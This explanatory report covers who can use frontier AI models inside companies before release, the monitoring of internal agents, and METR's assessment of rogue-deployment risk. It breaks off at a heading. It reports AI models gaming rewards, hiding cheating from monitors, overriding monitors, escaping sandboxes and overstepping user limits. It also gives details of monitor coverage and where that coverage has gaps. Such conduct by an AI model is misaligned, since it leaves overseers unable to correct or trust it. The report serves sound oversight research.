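# Who Has Access to Frontier AI Models Inside Companies Before They Are Tested and Released

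## What happens to a model between the start of training and its release?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before its public release, a model exists for weeks or months inside the company, where engineers train it, test it and often use it in their work. During this period, the people with access are mostly employees, along with some outside testers and business partners. Both what these people can do with the model and what the model can do on the company's computers change from one stage of development to the next.

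### The stages of development

A model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and a model has a very long list of them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

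During training, engineers periodically save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or, in Anthropic's usage, snapshots. Staff can run a checkpoint, test it, or train it further in a new direction, so what the public later knows as one model is several related versions.

After pretraining, developers refine the base model. They may train it on chosen examples of good answers, and they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards some outputs and penalises others. A task together with its scoring rule is called a training environment. One environment might present a broken program and reward the model when the program passes its tests. A model can also earn that reward by deleting the tests, which engineers call reward hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their training environments as a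 source of the accidents of summer 2026.

Part of the later training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Companies also keep a helpful-only version, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse. Evaluators can use this version to test, for example, whether a model could help make a weapon, since they would learn little about its abilities if it refused.

A model by itself only takes in and produces text or other data. To let it act, engineers build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, which works towards a goal over many steps using a command line, a browser or other programs. The same model can answer questions in a chat window and, with a different scaffold, edit files on a company server. For training and testing, engineers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated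 computing environment meant to stop them from affecting other systems.

The company then deploys the model internally, meaning that its staff use it for real work rather than to test it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system at this stage as one that already performs tasks and generates value, but only within the organisation that created it. The company usually goes on to release the model to customers or the public, but it doesn't have to. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model, and that it did not plan to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

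These stages overlap in practice. For example, Anthropic was still training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning when it opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. For the next six weeks, employees worked with a series of unfinished versions as training continued and the company changed its methods several times in response to what staff saw the model do. On 7 April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, and gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software. It decided against general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

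### When the safety tests happen

A safety evaluation is a planned test of a model's dangerous abilities or tendencies, and its result informs a decision about the model's use. Mythos Preview's evaluations were spread across the whole period from the start of training to release, rather than combined into one large test at the end.

Anthropic checked its training environments for possible reward hacks before using them. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that this process missed some faulty environments. During training, staff ran automated audits of the model's behaviour and used other models to summarise several hundred thousand records of its attempts at tasks. Before letting the model work as an agent on internal systems, the company held it back for 24 hours while a team from several departments ran about a dozen quick assessments. The company also monitored the model while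 staff used it. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model too, some using an early snapshot.

The complaint that a company used a model "before evaluation" can mean different things. Taken literally, it means before any safety test, which does not describe Mythos Preview or Anthropic's earlier models. Staff could use those earlier models once tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. The complaint can also mean before the company had finished its full set of tests. This is true of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the system card on the final snapshot, which did not exist when internal use began. A critic may also mean that no one outside the company had tested the model yet, however much the company had tested it.

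Another difficulty is that a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested. Anthropic judged the final Mythos Preview much improved over the versions its staff had used earlier, and all the severe misbehaviour it reported came from those earlier versions. A reader who knows that the released model passed its tests still knows rather little about the model employees were running in early March.

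### The February 2026 rollback

Checkpoints also let a company undo training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview and restarted from an earlier point.

Staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their instructions, but the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. Staff also saw the model adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

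Neither habit does much damage by itself, but both are worrying because they suggest the model was learning to impress whoever scores the work rather than to do the work. Anthropic restored a checkpoint from before the model had picked up these habits and resumed training from there. It also changed the environments. Otherwise, the model would probably have learned the same habits from the same scoring rules within a few days.

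A rollback depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to reward hack, but Anthropic did not detect this until late in training, when going back would presumably have set training back far more than three days. The February repairs did not fix the wider problem. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for roughly a month, and during the freeze flagged over 10% of the environments then in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In some cases, human reviewers had approved environments that the automated monitors had correctly marked as suspect.

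### Why a model can do harm before release

Restoring old weights undoes what a model has learned, but it can't reverse what the model has already done or recover a copy that someone has already taken. In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, made a general argument from considerations like these in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

METR criticized the habit of treating release as the moment when danger begins, arguing that merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it in private can endanger people who are not customers. With cars and children's toys, the main risk falls on the customer, so a crash test before sale comes early enough. Powerful AI models are more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, where the law requires strong precautions long before anyone deploys a product.

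Theft is one of the three routes to harm in the argument. A thief who takes the weights can use the model whether or not the company ever releases it. METR pointed out that a company can end the risk from public or internal use by withdrawing the service or telling its staff to stop using the model, but it cannot end the risk of theft by halting training, because the weights still exist and still need guarding.

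A company's own people could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. A safety test run after months of internal use cannot prevent misuse during those months. METR also objected that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems.

The remaining risk comes from the model itself. An agent may pursue goals that nobody intended, and inside an AI company it would have unusual opportunities to sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or win over human supporters. METR thought this could happen even during training.

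METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to secure the weights before building even stronger models, monitor internal use, and disclose how they make such decisions. It considered tests before release probably necessary and did not want companies to drop them.

When METR wrote this, it was largely reasoning about what could happen. Real incidents have since come close to the third route, including the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models got out of a sealed sandbox during a test. But the evidence so far supports a narrower claim than METR's wording suggests. After investigating the misbehaviour of early Mythos Preview versions, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its assigned task by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden goal. A model like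 this is less sinister than one with plans of its own, but it can still break into a system that it was supposed to leave alone.

### What sets internal use apart

METR's argument shows that internal use can be dangerous, but not whether it is more dangerous than public use of the same model. Three months later, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, took up a similar question. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) identifies three features of internal deployment: weaker safeguards, privileged access and privileged uses.

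They called their point about safeguards speculative, since outsiders could see so little. They reasoned that safeguards often make a model less capable, and that a company has less reason to accept that loss for its own staff than for outside users who might embarrass it in public. Helpful-only models are the clearest example. If a company builds an internal tool on one, employees get abilities that no customer has. Kwon and Casper also describe companies using such models in research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful.

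Privileged access concerns who can use the model and how much access they have. Those with access might be the whole company, a few teams, or only the leadership, and increasingly they might be other AI systems. Insiders may also be able to change things that customers cannot, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. An employee who can edit the system prompt without restriction could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest.

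Stix and colleagues used the term "privileged uses" for the work the model does. This ranges from helping an employee with a query to running whole projects as a virtual worker, including research on the next model. To run projects, the model needs computing power, access to the company's code and permission to run the code it writes.

The description of internal uses has held up very well for at least one company. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily as an autonomous agent, in model training and security among other areas, although the model had no permission to manage access controls. The claim that safeguards are weaker internally is fair for refusals and filters, which protect against malicious users and which companies do relax for their own staff. It is doubtful for safeguards as a whole, because sandboxes and monitoring protect against the model's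 own actions, and a company may well do more of this for its internal agents than a typical customer would. Anthropic says that it monitors most of its internal agents and puts extra controls on the most autonomous ones.

### The case for early use

Despite the risks of internal use, the main reason to let staff use a model before every test is complete is that people find faults by using it. Software companies have long had their employees work with unfinished products, a practice known as dogfooding. Stix and colleagues were suspicious of this practice because they saw it as a way of learning about dangers only after something has failed.

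Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports the case for monitored internal use before release. A 24-hour review in February found no evidence of coherent unwanted goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic reported that the model's worst behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The review missed it partly because the automated auditor could not convincingly imitate the very long working sessions in which the trouble arose. Much of the behaviour was also so rare that seeing it once took an enormous number of sessions. And the group of testers, kept small for safety, could not supply the variety of tasks that a whole company does.

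A longer review would have eased some of this, but probably no review could have reproduced all of it. Staff found the faults, Anthropic adjusted the training, and the partners received a better model in April as a result.

The drawback of this method is that staff discovered these faults on real systems, with a model they had given broad permissions because it was so reliable most of the time. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first began using them, and it called a surprise of this kind "a concerning precedent".

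## Who uses a model before the public does?

The researchers who train a model and the teams that test it use it first. Most of the company's staff get it later, often before training ends. Some outsiders also use it before the public can: contractors who rate its answers, independent evaluators, and businesses the company has picked as early partners.

Anthropic has been unusually open about these groups. On 14 August 2026 it published its second Risk Report, a 186-page account of the dangers of its models and the mistakes it had made with them. No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic is therefore the best-documented company, but it may not be typical, and companies that report their failures tend to look worse than those that don't.

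### Researchers and evaluation teams

Training researchers have the earliest and deepest access, because they can run and retrain a checkpoint as soon as it exists. They can also make versions that nobody would release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an experiment in which Anthropic took an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to chase reward. The altered model cheated more when it had some idea that a grader would score its work. When researchers told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor. In settings with no hint of a grader, it still behaved much like an ordinary Claude model. Such experiments are useful for safety research, but they mean that a company's unreleased models include some that its staff have deliberately made worse.

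Few of the usual safeguards apply at this stage. An early checkpoint may not have learned to refuse harmful requests, and researchers need to see what it does without filters. The main protection is around the model's weights. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. The company lists nine other controls, but in the public version it blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which.

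Evaluation teams work with the same early snapshots, and often with helpful-only versions. To find out the worst the model can do, they give it hard tasks, tools and a sandbox, and try to provoke harmful behavior. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does this for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

Companies test unreleased models at such a scale that no person sees most of what the models do. In August 2026, Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR when it found a set of test runs in which models had unintended internet access. One of those runs, from January, had led to a security incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody had noticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its red team, other evaluations and training. Claude, rather than a person, reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out.

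### The rest of the staff

The largest change inside the company comes when the model moves from these teams to the general staff. General staff can't retrain the model, but they can use it on real projects, which for Mythos Preview included writing code and generating data.

Employees probably face fewer filters than customers do. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who had written a paper with top researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, that companies had often not deployed safeguards internally. Anthropic's Risk Report offers some support for this. The company's systems include a software flag for internal use that switches off the filters against biological weapons, so at least some of its own traffic runs without them by design.

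Anthropic relies more on monitoring. Its main system is "offline", meaning that it reads records of what a model did and does not stop the model from doing it. Two Claude models act as monitors. One reads only the output of the model under watch, and the other reads the prompt as well. They check very different shares of the traffic, as ai.rud.is and thezvi both set out:

| Traffic from most internal users | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
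|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic through the programming interface with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
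| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Another automated stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two categories it also discards most of the real problems. Researchers then read around 50 of the remaining cases a week.

The monitoring system doesn't cover every employee, and it misses some work on computing clusters that hold very sensitive resources, where coverage would matter most. There are also simple ways to turn it off. Anthropic left these weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of future models' training data. It also asked several models, including Mythos 5, to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and none of their answers included these. This is mildly reassuring about those models, though a model could also have identified a weakness and withheld it.

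The monitors mainly check for misconduct by the model, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging a task or weakening the company's security. An employee who used a cooperative model for a bad purpose might not trigger them. Anthropic plans to expand its logging and use it to look for concerning behaviour by human insiders too, but in August it was still some way from finishing this work.

### Contractors who rate the model's answers

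Companies also need many people to judge what the model writes. Anthropic's notice about its training data describes a process in which the model produces several answers to one prompt and human reviewers assess them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Anthropic then uses those judgements in training.

Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through these human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to supply and vet the contractors. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker in Anthropic's threat models, someone trying to make an already known chemical or biological weapon. The Next Web noted that the great majority of contractors were also free to hold open-ended conversations with the model.

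For those eleven months, none of this traffic passed through working biological-weapons filters. These filters, which Anthropic calls blocking classifiers, automatically check conversations and cut them off when the model might help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the contractor platforms lacked them from the start because someone had applied the flag for internal use to contractor traffic as well.

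The same flag switched off the logging, so the system kept no list of suspicious conversations and sent none to reviewers. If the filters had only stopped blocking, they would still have produced that list, and a reviewer might have noticed it within days. Without it, the only way to find out what people had asked was to go back through the raw transcripts.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message in the retained transcripts and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors try to get harmful answers out of a model so that the company can fix the weakness. The remaining 62 had no such explanation.

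Staff read all 62 of these, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered topics that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and the company believes an attacker would need sustained help over weeks.

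The review suggests that large-scale misuse is unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about a single careful attacker. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that such a person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming job would have served their purpose. Red-teaming is also especially good cover, because the job involves asking for dangerous information, and staff read only a sample of the red-teaming transcripts.

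People also disagree about how much help an attacker needs. thezvi argues, about biological risk in general, that one conversation could matter a great deal to somebody stuck on one step. If so, the shortness of the conversations is less reassuring than Anthropic suggests.

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports which models the contractors used during the eleven months, or how many were unreleased. Some were probably unfinished versions, an inference based on the fact that the ratings feed into training. Whether a model had been released matters less here, because the public was never supposed to have released models without their filters either.

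When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the gap was still open and the company did not know about it. That report did not treat the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In an August report, Anthropic corrected its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". (The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, the danger from a model's own unwanted behaviour, from "very low" to "low", but because of hacking incidents during tests.) Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other faults of this kind exist without its knowledge, which seems correct and more important than the change in rating.

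### The misused key to Mythos Preview

A smaller incident on the same platforms did involve a model that we know was unreleased. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors who worked for its data-labelling vendors had taken advantage of a flaw and obtained an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work.

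One of these was Mythos Preview, which was then open only to Anthropic's staff and selected partners. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biological filters running. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not get the weights or any customer data, or break into the company's core networks.

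Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that biological weapons were an unlikely motive and worries more about distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. There is no public evidence that the contractors did this. Still, Anthropic had decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and the company discovered the unauthorized use only after a tip from an outsider.

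### Outside evaluators and early partners

Other outsiders get access by invitation. Anthropic's transparency page (2026) names three evaluators: METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Outside testers, like the company's own, may get a less restricted model than any customer does. In late July 2026, the UK institute tested Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with its normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. It ran the same challenge on GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, with the filters against hacking turned off. Some of the runs ended in attacks on real targets. When Anthropic published its Risk Report about two weeks later, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts. A company can therefore know less than outside testers about what its own model did, at least for a while.

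METR has had a different kind of access, focused more on the company than on one model. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had several people inside Anthropic, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact anything not already public.

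Early-access partners, by contrast, get the model to use. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* quotes Anthropic's 7 April announcement of Mythos Preview, in which the company wrote that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic had also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Some outside companies thus had Mythos Preview not long after most Anthropic employees did, and well before the public knew it existed.

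The distinction between partner and public access is even less clear for later models. Mythos 5 is available by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released generally, has exactly the same weights but a broader set of blocking filters, so partners can do things with the model that the public can't.

### How far behind is the public?

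Mythos Preview still provides the clearest figure for the delay. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before it was announced. Most people waited longer, because the announcement gave them nothing to use and they had to wait for Fable 5.

Counting days does not measure how much better the internal model is. A month's delay on a trivial update hardly matters. Some observers therefore compare the models' abilities, using the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

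The index combines many benchmarks, since no single test works for long. Once every strong model scores close to 100% on a test, the test can't tell them apart, while a very hard one gives all the weaker models a zero. Epoch's solution is to fit a statistical model to the scores from many tests together. Each AI model gets a capability *C*, and each test gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then

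σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the expected score is one half. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through other models that overlap with both. Anthropic has its own version of the index, known as AECI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI to chart the company's internal snapshots alongside its public models. Brinton, a reader of the report, compared the two day by day from late February to late September 2026 in *If it's not safe for the public*. Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one. The average ranged from 4.5 to 5.4 depending on assumptions such as how to treat a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable.

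Points on this scale mean little unless converted into time. thezvi treats 1.5 points as about a month of progress, which would make 5 points a little more than three months. But the conversion depends on how fast scores are rising. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, 5 points would have been nearly twice as long a lead.

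Brinton's figure is one person's calculation from a published chart, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. It probably understates the lead of the people closest to training, because METR dated each internal snapshot by when most Anthropic employees could use it, and the researchers who made it had it before then. The figure is also an average. The gap shrinks when Anthropic releases a strong model and widens again when the next one reaches its staff.

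Outsiders can't check much of this. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster.

The gap has nonetheless become a political issue. Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for their internal AI research. Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days.

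### Models that stay inside the company

Some models have no planned public release. Anthropic's August Risk Report described two. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Model 2 is stronger and heavily used. Researchers use it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Brinton's comparison goes up to a Model 4, which most of Anthropic's employees could use by late September.

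Model 2 scores only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, with wide error bars. The difference is much larger on CoBench, a test in which the model has to find the underlying causes of real problems that Anthropic's staff solved in the past. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

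These scores need careful interpretation because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers that model's score. Mythos Preview still beat its successor. Even with that caveat, the scores suggest that a general index can miss an advantage in the specific work a company wants done. If Model 2 is unusually good at AI research and only slightly better at everything else, a gap in index points understates the advantage Anthropic's researchers have over others.

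Axios reported that Anthropic says it hasn't released Model 2 because it is one of the exploratory models the company trains and never intends to release. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal tasks, but suggests that the company might also consider it too dangerous to release, or worry that releasing it would help competitors catch up. Public information doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

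Anthropic took some precautions with Model 2. It first deployed the model in a limited way, in parts of the company with better controls, after a review that was mostly discussions among senior people. The review was much shorter than one before a public release, and reviewers had to rely largely on evidence from older checkpoints. By the time of the August report, Model 2 had still not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. When a model will never be released, no launch date sets a deadline for finishing those tests.

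METR later read a private version of the Risk Report and assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, including Model 2. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because AI is doing the work. Anthropic thought its models had not reached this threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they had.

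## What can AI agents do inside the companies that build them?

An unreleased model working as an agent inside its company gets much of what a new employee gets, including an account, a copy of the code and time on the company's computers. Anthropic says that a person checked in frequently on some of Mythos Preview's work and that the model did the rest largely alone.

### Where an agent's permissions come from

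At the start of a task, the scaffold sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, such as tools for editing files and running commands. The model replies with text requesting one of these tools. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then requests the next action. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model reports that it has finished. Some scaffolds also let the model keep notes between sessions or start other agents to work on parts of the task.

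An agent has the permissions of the account its scaffold runs under, because the company's computers check which account a command comes from, not whether a person or a model wrote it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video essay by Rob Wiblin, explains that agents at AI companies can usually use their operator's normal work tools, including those that start jobs in the cloud. Many people in tech companies also use "YOLO mode", which turns off confirmation prompts, so that the agent doesn't interrupt them before every action.

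An agent works under its user's login and has all of that user's permissions, even if the task needs only a few of them. When a company hires an employee, by contrast, a manager can choose permissions to suit the job.

Companies can set narrower limits. Anthropic, for example, did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls. But Anthropic wrote that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in its risk assessment, and that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the routes to harm it considered. These routes included the model sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, corrupting later models' training data and copying its own weights out of the company. If permissions don't prevent such actions, the company has to rely on the model not attempting them and on other safeguards to stop or catch it if it does.

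### An ordinary task, step by step

Suppose an engineer comes in one morning to find that a training job crashed overnight. The engineer asks an agent to find the fault, fix it and restart the job. The details vary between companies, but the task might go roughly like this:

1. The engineer types the request and starts the agent under their own account. A person has clearly approved this step, but what they have approved is a goal, and the agent will choose most of the actions.
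2. The agent reads the job's logs and the training code, using the engineer's permission to read both. Nobody approves this separately. The agent finds that the program crashed when it reached a damaged data file.
3. The agent edits its own copy of the code so that the program skips damaged files. This requires permission to write to that copy. If the confirmation prompts are on, the engineer sees the edit and approves it. If they are off, nobody does.
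4. The agent tests the corrected program on a small sample of data. It needs a machine with a few AI chips, which the engineer's normal allowance covers without further approval.
5. The agent proposes adding its change to the code that the whole team shares. This is the natural place for a second check, and a company may require another engineer or an automated reviewer to approve the change.
6. The agent restarts the job on the main cluster from the last checkpoint, using the engineer's permission to start large jobs. With the prompts off, it needs no new approval. The job has to load the model's weights, but the agent doesn't need a copy of them. OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires two people to approve access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours.
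7. The agent watches the job for an hour, then writes a summary. The engineer reads the summary and probably not the full record of what the agent did.

In this example, a person approved the start of the task and perhaps the change to the code. Nobody separately approved the restart, although it tied up a large number of expensive chips. The agent also made a small decision about training data by skipping damaged files. Skipping three files would hardly matter, but if a fault had damaged a third of the data, the new model would be trained on a rather different collection than its designers intended, and the engineer might not find out if the agent reported only that the job was running again.

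The check at step 5 also differs between companies. Google's engineers approve the code that AI writes. At Anthropic, a Claude model reviews proposed changes, and thezvi infers from the company's August Risk Report that people no longer do most of its internal code reviews.

### Anthropic's unmonitored agents

A task that went wrong at Anthropic shows how permissions can spread. The company disclosed the case in its August 2026 Risk Report, and thezvi summarises it. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting new agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of instructions left over from an earlier setup, the new agents would run without permission prompts or monitoring.

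The agent then deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. This drew attention to it, and the company shut it down.

Neither the people involved nor the agent seems to have intended any harm. The agent worked with the employee's access to the cluster, and could then set up more agents with fewer checks than anyone would have chosen for such a sensitive place. Anthropic found out because the mistake disrupted people's work. If the agents had done something wrong without causing disruption, they might have continued for much longer.

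At the end of August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its standard ones. These controls seem like the right kind of fix because they don't depend on each employee knowing which old instructions are still in use.

### How much of the work agents do

The most common figure is the share of new code that AI writes. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai put Google's share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall.

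This figure is a weaker measure of who does the work than it appears to be. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what a program should do and then have a model write it in two minutes. Google DeepMind gave a more useful number in October 2026, saying that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

The two figures are compatible because AI can write most of the lines while people decide what to build and correct the results. The October figure also implies that agents made about 12% of the changes without a person steering or contributing. That is a large amount of code at a company of Google's size, although someone may still have approved it.

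Research is harder to measure than code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that the company's overall process of AI research and development had not sped up significantly, although agents were automating some parts of it with humans still involved. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give agents more credit. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

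These statements are hard to reconcile completely, though agents could, for example, help greatly with debugging while the overall pace still depends on how quickly the company can run large experiments. The October finding deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up, because it came from a formal assessment and the November remark came from an interview.

Anthropic has been less specific about the share of work its models do. It described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. As of August, it still believed its models could not replace its whole research staff. thezvi agrees but thinks replacing the whole staff is a high bar, since Claude already does tasks that used to take up a large share of engineers' time.

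### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines what these agents might do if they acted against their company's wishes. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning (the text a model writes while working through a problem). Each also answered questions about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on all four.

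Most safety evaluations examine one model shortly before its release. METR assessed the companies instead, because the danger from an agent also depends on its permissions and on who is watching it. METR can also repeat this assessment at regular intervals, regardless of when models are released.

METR examined the risk of a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It considered the agents' means (which harmful actions they can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

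#### Means

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) bases its assessment of agents' abilities mainly on six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR also used information from the companies about the work their agents did. It found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at these companies. When agents could easily check their progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

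The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. In one test, METR's researcher at Anthropic wrote 32 plans for defeating the company's monitoring, half of them effective. The best internal Anthropic models did little better than chance at telling which plans were effective, 80,000 Hours reports. Wiblin also says that Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in four attempts when given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could.

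It makes sense that agents are better at writing code than at hiding from an investigation, given how companies train them. An agent can try a piece of code, see it fail and try again many times. It has had little chance to practise hiding from an investigation, which doesn't allow repeated attempts.

#### Motive

METR's evidence on motive is mostly about cheating. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what the user had allowed, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, because cheating becomes this common only on very hard or impossible tasks.

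One case is closer to a rogue deployment than the others. Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. The agent recognised that the task called for GPT-3.5, but it noticed that the scorer would check only the final output. It searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power inside an AI company, where there is a great deal of it, might look for more in the same way.

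METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that it still updates, contains 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its limits and tried to conceal something. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

So "motive" here mostly means an excessive determination to finish a task. Google's data are consistent with this. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) said it had analysed a million coding-agent tasks, and that most of the events its system flagged did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood the request or been too eager to complete it. This is somewhat reassuring about agents' intentions, but an overeager agent with an engineer's permissions can still start jobs that nobody asked for.

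#### Opportunity and METR's conclusion

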